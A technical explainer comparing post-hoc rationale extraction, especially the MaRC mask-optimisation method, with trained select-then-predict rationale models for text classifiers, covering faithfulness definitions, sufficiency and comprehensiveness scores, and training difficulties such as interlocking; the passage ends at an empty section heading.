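# Are rationales found without a trained extractor as faithful as those from trained rationale models?

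## What is a rationale, and when is it faithful?

A text classifier sorts text into fixed categories, e.g. film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and return a probability for each category. They are often accurate, but nobody can tell from a network's millions of weights why it classified a particular review as positive. Rationale extraction tries to explain such predictions. A rationale is a subset of the input, usually words or short passages, offered as the reason for the prediction. Researchers either train a model to select rationales, or leave a finished classifier unchanged and search each input for the words that account for its output. Whether the search gives explanations as accurate as the trained selector's depends on what "accurate" means and which model the rationale is supposed to explain.

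A rationale is a selection of words from a text that justifies a prediction about it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025; first released in 2023) illustrates this with the prediction "positive" for a review of the comedy *Life*, starring Eddie Murphy and Martin Lawrence. The review comes from a standard research collection of 2,000, and the classifier is a version of BERT, a widely used language network, trained only on the reviews' labels. The reviewer praises the pair's "marvelous chemistry", calls an earlier Murphy film "dreadful", and describes the plot at length, in which two men go to a Mississippi prison for a murder that the town sheriff committed. Someone who had to justify the label would probably point to the remarks on chemistry and acting and skip the plot.

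To test a selection by computer, researchers write it as a mask: a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per word. Let x_i stand for the numerical representation of word i, b for an uninformative stand-in, and λ_i for the mask value. Brinner and Zarrieß then compute the masked word as

masked x_i = λ_i · x_i + (1 − λ_i) · b

A mask value of 1 keeps the word, and a value of 0 replaces it completely with the padding symbol, a filler that appeared throughout training and that the network learned to treat as empty. A value of 0.5 gives the network an even blend of the two, which corresponds to no word in the language. A mask with in-between values effectively ranks the words. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers most often turn this ranking into a definite rationale by keeping the top k per cent of words and dropping the rest.

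A trained extractor is a model that has learned from many texts to make such selections. In the classic design, it passes only the selected words to a second model, the predictor, which classifies the review from those words alone. A post-hoc explanation starts with an existing classifier that takes the whole review as input, and the explanation method works out which words mattered. MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß's post-hoc method, runs a new numerical search for a good mask on every review. The search leaves the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same.

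### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the definition of faithfulness that later work usually cites. A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will trust it, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

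A rationale's overlap with human highlights doesn't measure its faithfulness. Many datasets include highlights of the words that support the correct label, but the annotators who marked them didn't know what the classifier based its output on. Suppose the *Life* review ended with "8/10", and the classifier had learned to rely almost entirely on the number at the end. Annotators would still highlight the passages about the chemistry and the acting. A rationale made up of those passages would match the highlights perfectly but would be unfaithful, because the classifier barely used them. A rationale consisting of "8/10" would be faithful despite having no overlap with the highlights.

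Shortcuts of this kind are a practical concern. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a tool that edits a text as little as possible to change a classifier's prediction. One of the two uses it proposes for the tool is finding accidental regularities that a classifier has learned from its dataset.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. They extend this rule to tests of whether explanations help users. A system could, for example, highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the classifier's errors, even though every highlight would misrepresent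 how the classifier works.

Highlights also vary between rounds of annotation. In the film-review collection, the original annotators marked 7.2% of the words on average, while annotators in a later round, who were asked to mark all the evidence, marked 31.4%. The same rationale from the same classifier can therefore overlap well with one set of highlights and badly with the other.

No one can directly compare a network's reasoning process with an explanation of it, so the available tests of faithfulness all rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too. The third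 is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The third assumption justifies the simplest kind of test, erasure, which deletes the words that supposedly mattered and checks whether the prediction changes. It is clearly false in some cases, since the word "good" contributes something quite different after "not", and Jacovi and Goldberg record it without endorsing it. They expect no method to be strictly faithful, because any explanation shorter than the full computation loses information, and they ask researchers to report degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

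### Two scores for a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, turned erasure into two scores that later papers commonly report. Write p for the probability that the classifier assigns to the category it predicted on the full text. Then

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

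Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the whole *Life* review, 0.90 when everything but the rationale is blanked out, and 0.40 when only the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and it should be low because the rationale should be enough to support the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and it should be high because removing the rationale should weaken the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means a more sufficient rationale.

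Either score can also be negative. If the classifier gave the rationale alone 0.98, sufficiency would be −0.03. This could happen if the rest of the text, such as the aside about the dreadful earlier film, lowered the classifier's confidence. A negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident when the rationale was removed, so the rationale was probably not the reason for its prediction.

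Sufficiency and comprehensiveness catch different failures. Suppose a review praises the acting in two places, each enough to settle the label. A rationale that contains only one of them has a sufficiency near 0, which is excellent, but also a comprehensiveness near 0, which is poor, because the other passage keeps the prediction in place. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports a real case from Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. The annotators had marked one attack in a comment and missed another, and removing the marked one lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001. Length also matters, because a rationale that consists of the entire review explains nothing, yet has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness.

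For that reason, and because many methods output a ranking of words with no natural cut-off, researchers compute the scores at several lengths and average them. DeYoung and colleagues keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. If a ranking's sufficiency at these lengths were 0.45, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01, the average would be 0.176. Brinner and Zarrieß use 19 lengths, from 5% to 95% in steps of five. Many of these selections are so long that almost any ranking would preserve the prediction, so the same ranking would tend to get a lower (better) average sufficiency than it would with DeYoung and colleagues' lengths. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. An averaged score also measures the whole ranking, not the rationale of a single length that a reader sees.

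Papers also differ in ways that are easy to miss. Carton and colleagues define sufficiency as 1 minus the drop, so that higher is better, and the *Life* rationale gets 0.95 instead of 0.05. They also rescale both scores using the classifier's output on an empty text. They do this because one classifier strongly favours "no attack" even on an empty text, which makes an empty rationale look perfectly sufficient for every harmless comment. If the film classifier gave "positive" 0.30 on a blank page, the largest drop that blanking could cause would be 0.65, and an empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 1 − 0.65, or 0.35. The rescaled sufficiency of the *Life* rationale would then be (0.95 − 0.35) / 0.65, or about 0.92, and its rescaled comprehensiveness would be 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022)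 defines "sufficiency" differently, as how often other texts that contain the same highlighted words get the same label.

Papers also differ on which category p refers to. DeYoung and colleagues use the category the classifier predicted, while Brinner and Zarrieß use the correct one. These differ only when the classifier gets a review wrong, in which case Brinner and Zarrieß's version measures support for an answer the classifier did not give. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using correct labels in faithfulness tests because wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones.

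Carton and colleagues tested human highlights on six datasets with four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, and found that the highlights did not reliably score well. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler methods. Chan and colleagues made a more direct comparison on short film-review snippets. They trained one classifier to rely on human highlights and another to rely on words chosen by integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that computes each word's importance from the network's own derivatives. The highlights scored 100 on overlap with themselves, against 48 for integrated gradients, but had worse sufficiency (0.249 against 0.171) and comprehensiveness (0.232 against 0.292). This result is only suggestive, because the comprehensiveness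 gap is small next to the variation between training runs and each set of rationales had its own classifier. It does show that rationales with a perfect overlap score can have middling faithfulness scores.

Conversely, a rationale can score well on faithfulness and still not convince a human expert. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied several post-hoc methods to a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They rescaled the two scores much as Carton and colleagues do, so that higher is better for both. MaRC did best, with 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. A legal expert then read MaRC's rationales for ten cases and judged that in seven of them the extracts neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to conclude that there was one. Many of the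 extracts in the study were snippets without a subject or a verb. One expert and ten cases make a small sample, and the expert was judging whether the text was enough to decide the case, not whether it kept the classifier's probability stable. The definitions lead us to expect these two tests to differ, because a fragment that no lawyer would accept as a reason may still be what moved the classifier.

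### Three claims in one question

Brinner and Zarrieß concluded from their experiments that rationale extraction is possible "without training a specialized model". Readers can interpret this conclusion, and the wider question of whether trained extractors are necessary, in at least three ways, each requiring different evidence.

The extraction claim is that a method with no trained extractor can find rationales resembling those that people mark. Overlap with human highlights is the right evidence for this claim. This reading is the closest to Brinner and Zarrieß's wording, since they base their conclusion on how well MaRC's rationales agree with the annotators'. Even perfect agreement would not settle whether the rationales are faithful, as the "8/10" example shows.

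The claim is that rationales found without a trained extractor are faithful to the classifier they explain. The evidence comes from sufficiency, comprehensiveness and other tests on one fixed classifier. These tests compare methods fairly because the model and the texts stay the same and only the ranking of words changes.

The parity claim is that these rationales are as faithful to their classifier as a trained extractor's rationales are to its own predictor. It is the most ambitious of the claims because it compares explanations of two different models. A post-hoc rationale for the *Life* review explains a BERT classifier that received the full review, while a trained extractor's rationale explains a predictor that received only the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß left trained extractors out of their comparison partly because such models "do not produce explanations for existing models",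 so the faithfulness scores, as they use them, do not apply. Their results can therefore support the extraction and faithfulness claims, but they include no test of parity.

*ERASER* does not fill the gap either. DeYoung and colleagues computed the two scores for methods that rank words. For models that select first and predict afterwards, they reported only agreement with human highlights, reasoning that such models are faithful by construction because we know which words the predictor had. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) is about free-text explanations, but its distinction between explanatory and causal faithfulness is useful here. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided, and any kind of explanation can have it. Causal faithfulness also requires that the prediction depend on the explanation, so the explanation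 must come first. Select-then-predict models have this order built in. Post-hoc methods cannot have it, so if parity meant causal faithfulness, they would fail by definition and no experiment would be needed.

The parity claim is therefore most interesting when it concerns explanatory faithfulness, where a trained extractor is not automatically better. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. We can know which words reached the predictor without knowing which of them it used or why the extractor chose those words. Chan and colleagues add that the construction can guarantee at most sufficiency, not comprehensiveness. Even the sufficiency guarantee is somewhat empty. If p(full text) means the pair's actual output, it is already the probability on the rationale alone, so sufficiency is 0 whatever words the extractor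 picked. If it means the predictor's output when given the entire review, it depends on a kind of input the predictor was never trained on.

Even if a researcher found a way to score both kinds of rationale, the scores would reflect how the models behave as well as how good the explanations are. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, measured how large the model's effect can be. They took BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for the same tasks, ranked the words with the same explanation method, and masked them from the top until the prediction changed. The fewer words this took, the higher the faithfulness score. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, the two classifiers were about equally good, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 90.3 and 90.7, but their faithfulness scores were 30.4 for BERT and 11.8 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction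 never changed during masking on 86% of the comments, against 9% for BERT. This was arguably a strength, because about nine in ten of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that scores of this type can rank explanations of one model but should not be used to rank models against each other. If a post-hoc rationale scores 0.05 on its classifier and a trained extractor's rationale scores 0.10 on its predictor, the rationales might differ in faithfulness, or the two networks might only react differently to masked text.

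## How do trained rationale extractors work?

Trained extractors usually learn what to select from the same labels that a classifier learns from, without any human highlights. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the pairing of extractor and predictor that most later work follows. They trained the two networks together on reviews from a beer website to predict the reviewers' ratings of each beer's appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth).

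### Selecting and predicting

For each word, the extractor outputs a probability of keeping it. A random draw turns these probabilities into a mask of ones (keep) and zeros (drop). In the simpler version, the draws for different words are independent. Lei and colleagues also built a version in which each draw depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained both networks to reduce this cost:

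cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The squared error favours selections from which the predictor can recover the rating. Without the λ₁ term, the extractor could keep the entire review, and without the λ₂ term, it could pick isolated words throughout the text. If it keeps three adjacent words in the middle of a sentence, they cause two switches, whereas three scattered words cause six. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which is typical of the settings Lei and colleagues used, the penalties total 0.0021 for the adjacent words and 0.0045 for the scattered ones. That difference is large enough to matter, since the same type of predictor had an average squared error of 0.0087 on full reviews.

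Lei and colleagues checked the rationales on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the topic of each sentence. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, and the figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. An attention model, which weights all the words instead of selecting some, reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. An extractor can therefore learn to find the relevant sentences from labels alone, although this result is about plausibility, not faithfulness. Training on subsets of reviews with less correlated ratings also helped, because beers that look good tend to get good marks for smell too.

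### Why sampling makes training hard

To train a neural network, the training program computes the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This works for the predictor, but the extractor's weights affect the loss only through the randomly drawn mask. Raising a word's probability from 0.70 to 0.71 usually leaves the mask unchanged, but occasionally changes it and makes the loss jump. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but a review of average length (145 words) has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, or about 4 × 10⁴³, which is too many to average over.

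Lei and colleagues used a method known as REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient from a few sampled masks. It relies on the identity

gradient of the average cost = average of [cost of the mask × gradient of log(probability of the mask)]

In effect, each update lowers the probability of high-loss masks more than that of low-loss ones. The estimate is noisy because each mask gets a single loss value, which doesn't separate the effects of individual words. If a draw from the *Life* review kept "marvelous chemistry" along with "sheriff" and "Mississippi", the loss might be low because of the praise, but the update would credit the place name just as much. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT version of this model five times on short film-review sentences, changing only the random seed, and its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to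 0.84.

Other researchers replaced the yes-or-no draw with a smooth approximation. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to a word's scores for "keep" and "drop" and converts them to a value between 0 and 1. A setting called the temperature controls how close that value is to 0 or 1. In the "straight-through" variant, the predictor still receives a strict 0 or 1, but the training program computes gradients as if the mask were smooth. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, instead drew mask values from a distribution called HardKuma, which can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. On the beer reviews, this gave lower prediction errors than their own reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model. But training was still unreliable, and Jain and colleagues found that both kinds of model tended to select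 either the entire text or nothing.

### A third network for the words left out

Nothing in Lei and colleagues' cost depends on the dropped words, so the extractor can leave out strong evidence. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, therefore added a complement predictor, a third network that learns to predict the label from the dropped words. The extractor receives an extra penalty whenever this network does too well:

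penalty = max(0, loss on the rationale − loss on the dropped words + h)

Here a loss measures how badly a network predicts the label, and h is how much higher the loss on the dropped words must be than the loss on the rationale to avoid a penalty. With h = 0.5 and a loss of 0.3 on the rationale, a loss of 0.4 on the dropped words gives a penalty of 0.4. If the loss on the dropped words rises to 0.9, the penalty disappears. The penalty also discourages extractors from signalling the label with meaningless words such as punctuation marks, because the real evidence would then be among the dropped words and keep their loss low.

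When the model kept 20% of each beer review, adding the third network, the complement predictor, raised the share of human-highlighted words it found from 80.0% to 85.2%, with almost no change in accuracy. In a harder test on short passages that were only about appearance, a network could still predict the label from the dropped words 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the penalty and about 51% for a network given no words. Much of the evidence therefore stayed outside the rationale. The complement predictor shows whether the dropped words contain evidence for the label, whereas the comprehensiveness score shows how much a given classifier relied on the rationale words that were removed.

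### FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and score each word's importance to it with a post-hoc method. They used gradients and the classifier's attention weights.
2. Turn the scores into a rationale by keeping either the top k words or the continuous passage of k words with the highest total score.
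3. Train a new classifier on these snippets only. This is the predictor, and it never receives a full text.

The second step can include an extractor that learns to imitate the selections, but training one did not improve the results. The extractor was useful mainly for adding human highlights to the training data, which helped a little on one of two datasets.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories, using the best variant of each method.

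| Dataset | Words kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH did better than Lei and colleagues' method on four of the five datasets, and its results varied less between runs. On the film-review sentences, its best variants stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. HardKuma did worse than both methods on every dataset Jain and colleagues tested it on. The comparison somewhat favours FRESH, since it had four variants to choose from and Lei and colleagues' method had two. Jain and colleagues also adjusted only the top two layers of BERT, which they acknowledge may hurt methods that blank out words during training, such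 as HardKuma.

FRESH starts from importance scores for a finished classifier, as a post-hoc method does, and in its simplest form it has no trained extractor. A new predictor then makes its predictions from the rationale alone, as in a rationale model. FRESH accepts any importance score, so it could use MaRC's masks. The rationales would then explain the new predictor, but whether they were faithful to the original classifier would remain an open question. The new predictor's accuracy would not settle it, because a snippet can contain plenty of evidence that the original classifier never used. In Jain and colleagues' user study, people who saw a random continuous passage making up 30% of a film review still identified its label 84% of the time, compared with 92% for passages from FRESH.

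### Faithful by construction

Supporters of select-then-predict models argue that their rationales are faithful by design, so nobody needs to measure it. The argument is short:

- **Premise 1:** The predictor receives the selected words and nothing else from the text.
- **Premise 2:** A trained network's output depends only on what it receives.
- **Conclusion:** Once the selection is fixed, no unselected word can affect the prediction.

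The argument is valid however complicated the predictor is. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion". MaRC lacks this property because its classifier reads the whole text, so any word might have contributed. The argument also doesn't require a trained extractor. It applies to FRESH with a simple top-k rule, and would apply even if someone picked the words at random.

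Some descriptions overstate this conclusion. For example, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), which trains a rationale model of this type, infers that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". But the premises rule out only the words the predictor didn't receive, and it may not have used every word it did receive.

The argument also doesn't show why the extractor selected those words, a limitation that Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The extractor reads the full text, so an unselected word can change the prediction by changing the selection. Suppose a model reads the *Life* review with "8/10" at the end and selects "marvelous chemistry". With "2/10" at the end, it might select "dreadful" instead and predict "negative". The score would have determined the outcome without appearing in either rationale. This route is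 explicit in one of Yu and colleagues' 2019 models, where an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the full text before the extractor selects a rationale, and the extractor receives that label along with the review. Combined with the complement predictor, this raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.2% with 10% of the words kept, close to the 87.6% of a full-text classifier.

The guarantee also covers only the rationale model's own predictions, because such a model replaces an existing classifier rather than explaining it. Lei and colleagues' training loss, for instance, doesn't include any other classifier's output. Switching from the existing classifier to the rationale model would make the guarantee relevant, but it often lowers accuracy. With FRESH, the drop was 0.01 on full film reviews and 0.09 on single sentences. Those sentences average 17 words, so a 20% rationale is only three or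 four words long.

### How the two networks get stuck

Joint training has another problem besides noisy gradients. The predictor only learns about words that the extractor selects, so it can become good at using a poor selection and bad at using a better one. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking, and illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which the extractor selects one. These are the losses in their example:

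| | Predictor fitted to the better sentence | Predictor fitted to the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training starts in the bottom right cell, with a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the extractor changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes. Both would have to change together to reach the loss of 1.

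Changing the extractor gradually doesn't help either. If the extractor selects the better sentence with probability q, the average loss is q + 20(1 − q) with the predictor in the left column and 10q + 2(1 − q) with the one in the right column. The lower of the two starts at 2 when q = 0, rises to about 7.3 at q = 2/3, and then falls to 1 at q = 1. Training that only moves toward lower loss therefore can't get from q = 0 to q = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the lowest loss any predictor can achieve is a concave function of the selection probabilities, so poor solutions can be local minima at the edges of the probability range.

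They also caused the failure deliberately. They first trained the predictor for 20 rounds on the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole model to predict the palate rating. The extractor then selected the opening sentence in every test review. Its overlap with the human highlights was close to zero, but accuracy was still 75.6%, presumably because the ratings are correlated. The argument for faithfulness by construction applies equally to this model, since its predictor used only the opening sentence.

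Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text with soft weights, and trains the two predictors to agree. The soft predictor has a better-shaped loss under certain assumptions, but users receive only the prediction made from the strict selection. With normal training, A2R raised the overlap for palate from 51.0 to 58.0 but hardly changed it for appearance, where they saw no severe interlocking. A2R failed in the palate experiment just described, and *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that it cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) train the two networks separately and look for good extractors with a genetic search, which varies and recombines candidate solutions instead of following gradients. FRESH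 also avoids interlocking because its extractor gets no feedback from the predictor, but this means the predictor cannot correct a bad selection.

### New training objectives

Most of these models are trained to select the words that give the predictor the most information about the label, an objective called maximum mutual information (MMI). Recent papers keep, change or abandon this objective. They measure success mainly by overlap with human highlights, so the improvements described below are in plausibility.

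*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) keeps the joint objective and uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax for the selection. It adds knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, and uses the same temperature schedule for both selection and distillation.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, add a term because they found that selection can create false patterns even in clean data. If an extractor happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which encourages the extractor to pick more of them. They use another network to search each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label, and train the predictor to answer 50/50 on those words. With about 10% of the words kept, this raised overlap on the beer-appearance reviews from 48.8 to 57.8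 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%, although each text result comes from a single random seed.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, replace MMI as the extractor's objective because, they argue, it has diminishing returns. If a restaurant review contains two equally strong sentences of praise, one might raise the predictor's probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.95, and both together might raise it to 0.998, so the extractor gains almost nothing by finding the second. In a test on beer reviews, they mixed human-highlighted words with random ones and found that the predictor's loss fell more slowly once over 60% of the words were highlighted ones.

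Their alternative uses the predictor's internal representation of the rationale, which is a long list of numbers. Inputs that resemble what a network has learned tend to produce a representation with a large norm (overall size), while unfamiliar inputs produce a small one. The extractor therefore minimises

−log(norm of the rationale's representation)

plus the usual penalties, and the predictor still learns from the labels. At about 15% of the words, overlap rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 for hotel cleanliness. Combining the new objective with MMI gave 75.2 and 40.4. The predictor still receives only the rationale, so the exclusion guarantee survives.

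It does not hold for the more radical proposal in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Their extractor looks for the words whose removal changes the prediction most, which is close to what the comprehensiveness score measures. This helps with misleading correlations. If a review describes both taste and appearance, removing the remarks on taste should not change a prediction about appearance while the remarks on appearance remain. On the palate reviews, with 10% of the words kept, overlap was 63.5, against 53.1 for the best earlier method they tested. But their predictor trains on full texts and on texts with the rationale removed, never on the rationale alone. Premise 1 is therefore false for this model, and its rationales have to be tested for faithfulness, as a post-hoc method's would be.

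## How can a rationale be found without training an extractor?

MaRC, short for "mask-based rationale creation", needs a trained classifier, one text and a category to explain. It gives each word a mask value and runs the masked text through the classifier. It then adjusts the values step by step until the kept words support the category and the removed words don't, using gradient descent, the technique that normally trains a network's weights. Because mask values vary smoothly between 0 and 1, MaRC avoids the random yes-or-no choices that make Lei and colleagues' extractor hard to train.

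### What the search minimises

MaRC makes two versions of the text. One is the blend of words (x) and padding (b) described earlier, and the other, the complement, reverses the mask λ:

kept text: x̃ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

complement: x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

A word with a mask value of 0.9 is thus 90% present in the kept text and 10% present in the complement. For a category c, Brinner and Zarrieß search for the mask that minimises

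−L(x̃, c) + L(x̃ᶜ, c) + sparsity penalty + smoothness penalty

where L measures how strongly the classifier assigns a text to c. In their text experiments, L is the natural logarithm of c's probability.

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the kept part of the *Life* review and 0.40 on the complement. The first two terms are then −ln 0.90 = 0.11 and ln 0.40 = −0.92, and their sum is −0.81. If the mask also kept a second passage of praise, the probabilities might become 0.95 and 0.10, and the sum would fall to 0.05 − 2.30 = −2.25. The first term differs little between the two masks (0.11 and 0.05), so without the complement term the search could end with a mask that keeps only one convincing passage. When Brinner and Zarrieß dropped the complement term, the average comprehensiveness score fell from 0.518 to 0.304.

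The first term can't go below 0, but the second has no lower limit. Reducing the complement's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the total by 2.3, and so does reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001. With only two categories, the complement must almost certainly be negative for its probability of being positive to get that low. The total therefore falls furthest when the complement sounds negative, like the remark about the dreadful earlier film, rather than when it merely lacks evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß's later trained model, described in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, removes this incentive by adding the complement to the loss only while its probability for c is above a set threshold.

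The sparsity penalty is the square of the average mask value, multiplied by a constant that Brinner and Zarrieß set to 1 for text. Without the penalty, a mask that kept the entire review would do well on the first two terms, since the kept text would be the original and the complement would be empty. Because of the squaring, each additional word adds more to the penalty as the rationale grows. Raising the average mask value from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

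### Evidence for a category, or evidence against its rivals

The choice of L affects which words the search keeps. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The log-probability of c can therefore rise either because the evidence for c gets stronger or because the evidence for other categories disappears. Brinner and Zarrieß's alternative ignores the other categories. It is the logarithm of the sigmoid of c's own logit, where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

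Suppose an image classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves. Both logits are 4 when the whole animal is visible, but when only the face is visible, they are 3 for "husky" and −1 for "wolf". The probability of "husky" is 0.50 for the whole animal and 0.98 for the face, so a search based on log-probability would keep only the face. The sigmoid of the "husky" logit is 0.98 for the whole animal and 0.95 for the face, so a search based on the sigmoid would also keep the body, unless the sparsity penalty outweighed the difference. Brinner and Zarrieß saw this effect in a photograph of an animal, where the log-probability mask covered just the head and tail, while a score weighted 90% sigmoid and 10% probability highlighted everything that indicated the category without strongly indicating another.

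The log-probability explains why the classifier chose c over the alternatives, while the sigmoid explains what it counts as a sign of c at all. In the *Life* review, the sentence that mentions the dreadful film also says that Murphy seems headed for a comeback. A search based on log-probability would tend to drop such a mixed sentence, whereas one based on the sigmoid could keep it. The log-probability more closely matches the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which use the same probabilities.

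### How words influence their neighbours

People usually highlight phrases, not isolated words. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that a rationale should include context even when the context seems to add nothing. Only the surrounding words can confirm, for instance, that "good" doesn't follow "not". MaRC therefore doesn't adjust the mask values directly. Each word i has a weight w_i and a spread σ_i, and the mask value of word j is

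λ_j = sigmoid( Σ_i w_i · exp(−d(i, j)² / σ_i) )

where d(i, j) is the number of positions between the two words. A word's own weight counts in full, and the weights of other words count less the further away they are. The larger a word's spread, the further its influence reaches.

Take five words with weights −2, −2, 3, −2 and −2, so that only the middle one has a positive weight. If every spread is 0.1, a neighbour's weight is multiplied by e^−10, or about 0.00005. The sum for the middle word is then almost exactly 3, and its mask value is 0.95. If every spread is 2, the weights of adjacent words are multiplied by 0.607 and those of words two positions away by 0.135. The sum for the middle word becomes

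3 − 2 · 2 · 0.607 − 2 · 2 · 0.135 = 0.03

and its mask value drops to 0.51. The table also shows what happens to a run of three positive weights.

| Weights | Spread | Mask values |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, 3, −2, −2 | 0.1 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.95, 0.12, 0.12 |
| −2, −2, 3, −2, −2 | 2 | 0.06, 0.16, 0.51, 0.16, 0.06 |
| −2, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 0.56, 0.98, 1.00, 0.98, 0.56 |

A large spread lowers an isolated peak, while words in a run raise each other's mask values. The run also raises the mask values of the words at its edges to 0.56, even though their weights are negative.

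The smoothness penalty encourages large spreads. It equals −1.2 times the average of ln σ_i, so reducing every spread from 2 to 0.1 raises the penalty by 1.2 · ln 20, or about 3.6. In a 400-word review, the same reduction for a single word raises it by only 0.009. The search can therefore still produce a sharp boundary where the classifier's output depends on having one.

Some words in a long span may be selected because of the smoothness penalty rather than because the classifier needed them. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the penalty, the score for matching whole human-marked spans fell from 0.163 to 0.091, but comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535. On this evidence, the penalty mainly makes the rationales more plausible. In the European Court of Human Rights cases, Namazov and colleagues found that even with the penalty, MaRC selected an average of 29 separate passages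 per case, each about 18 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

### From image masks to text masks

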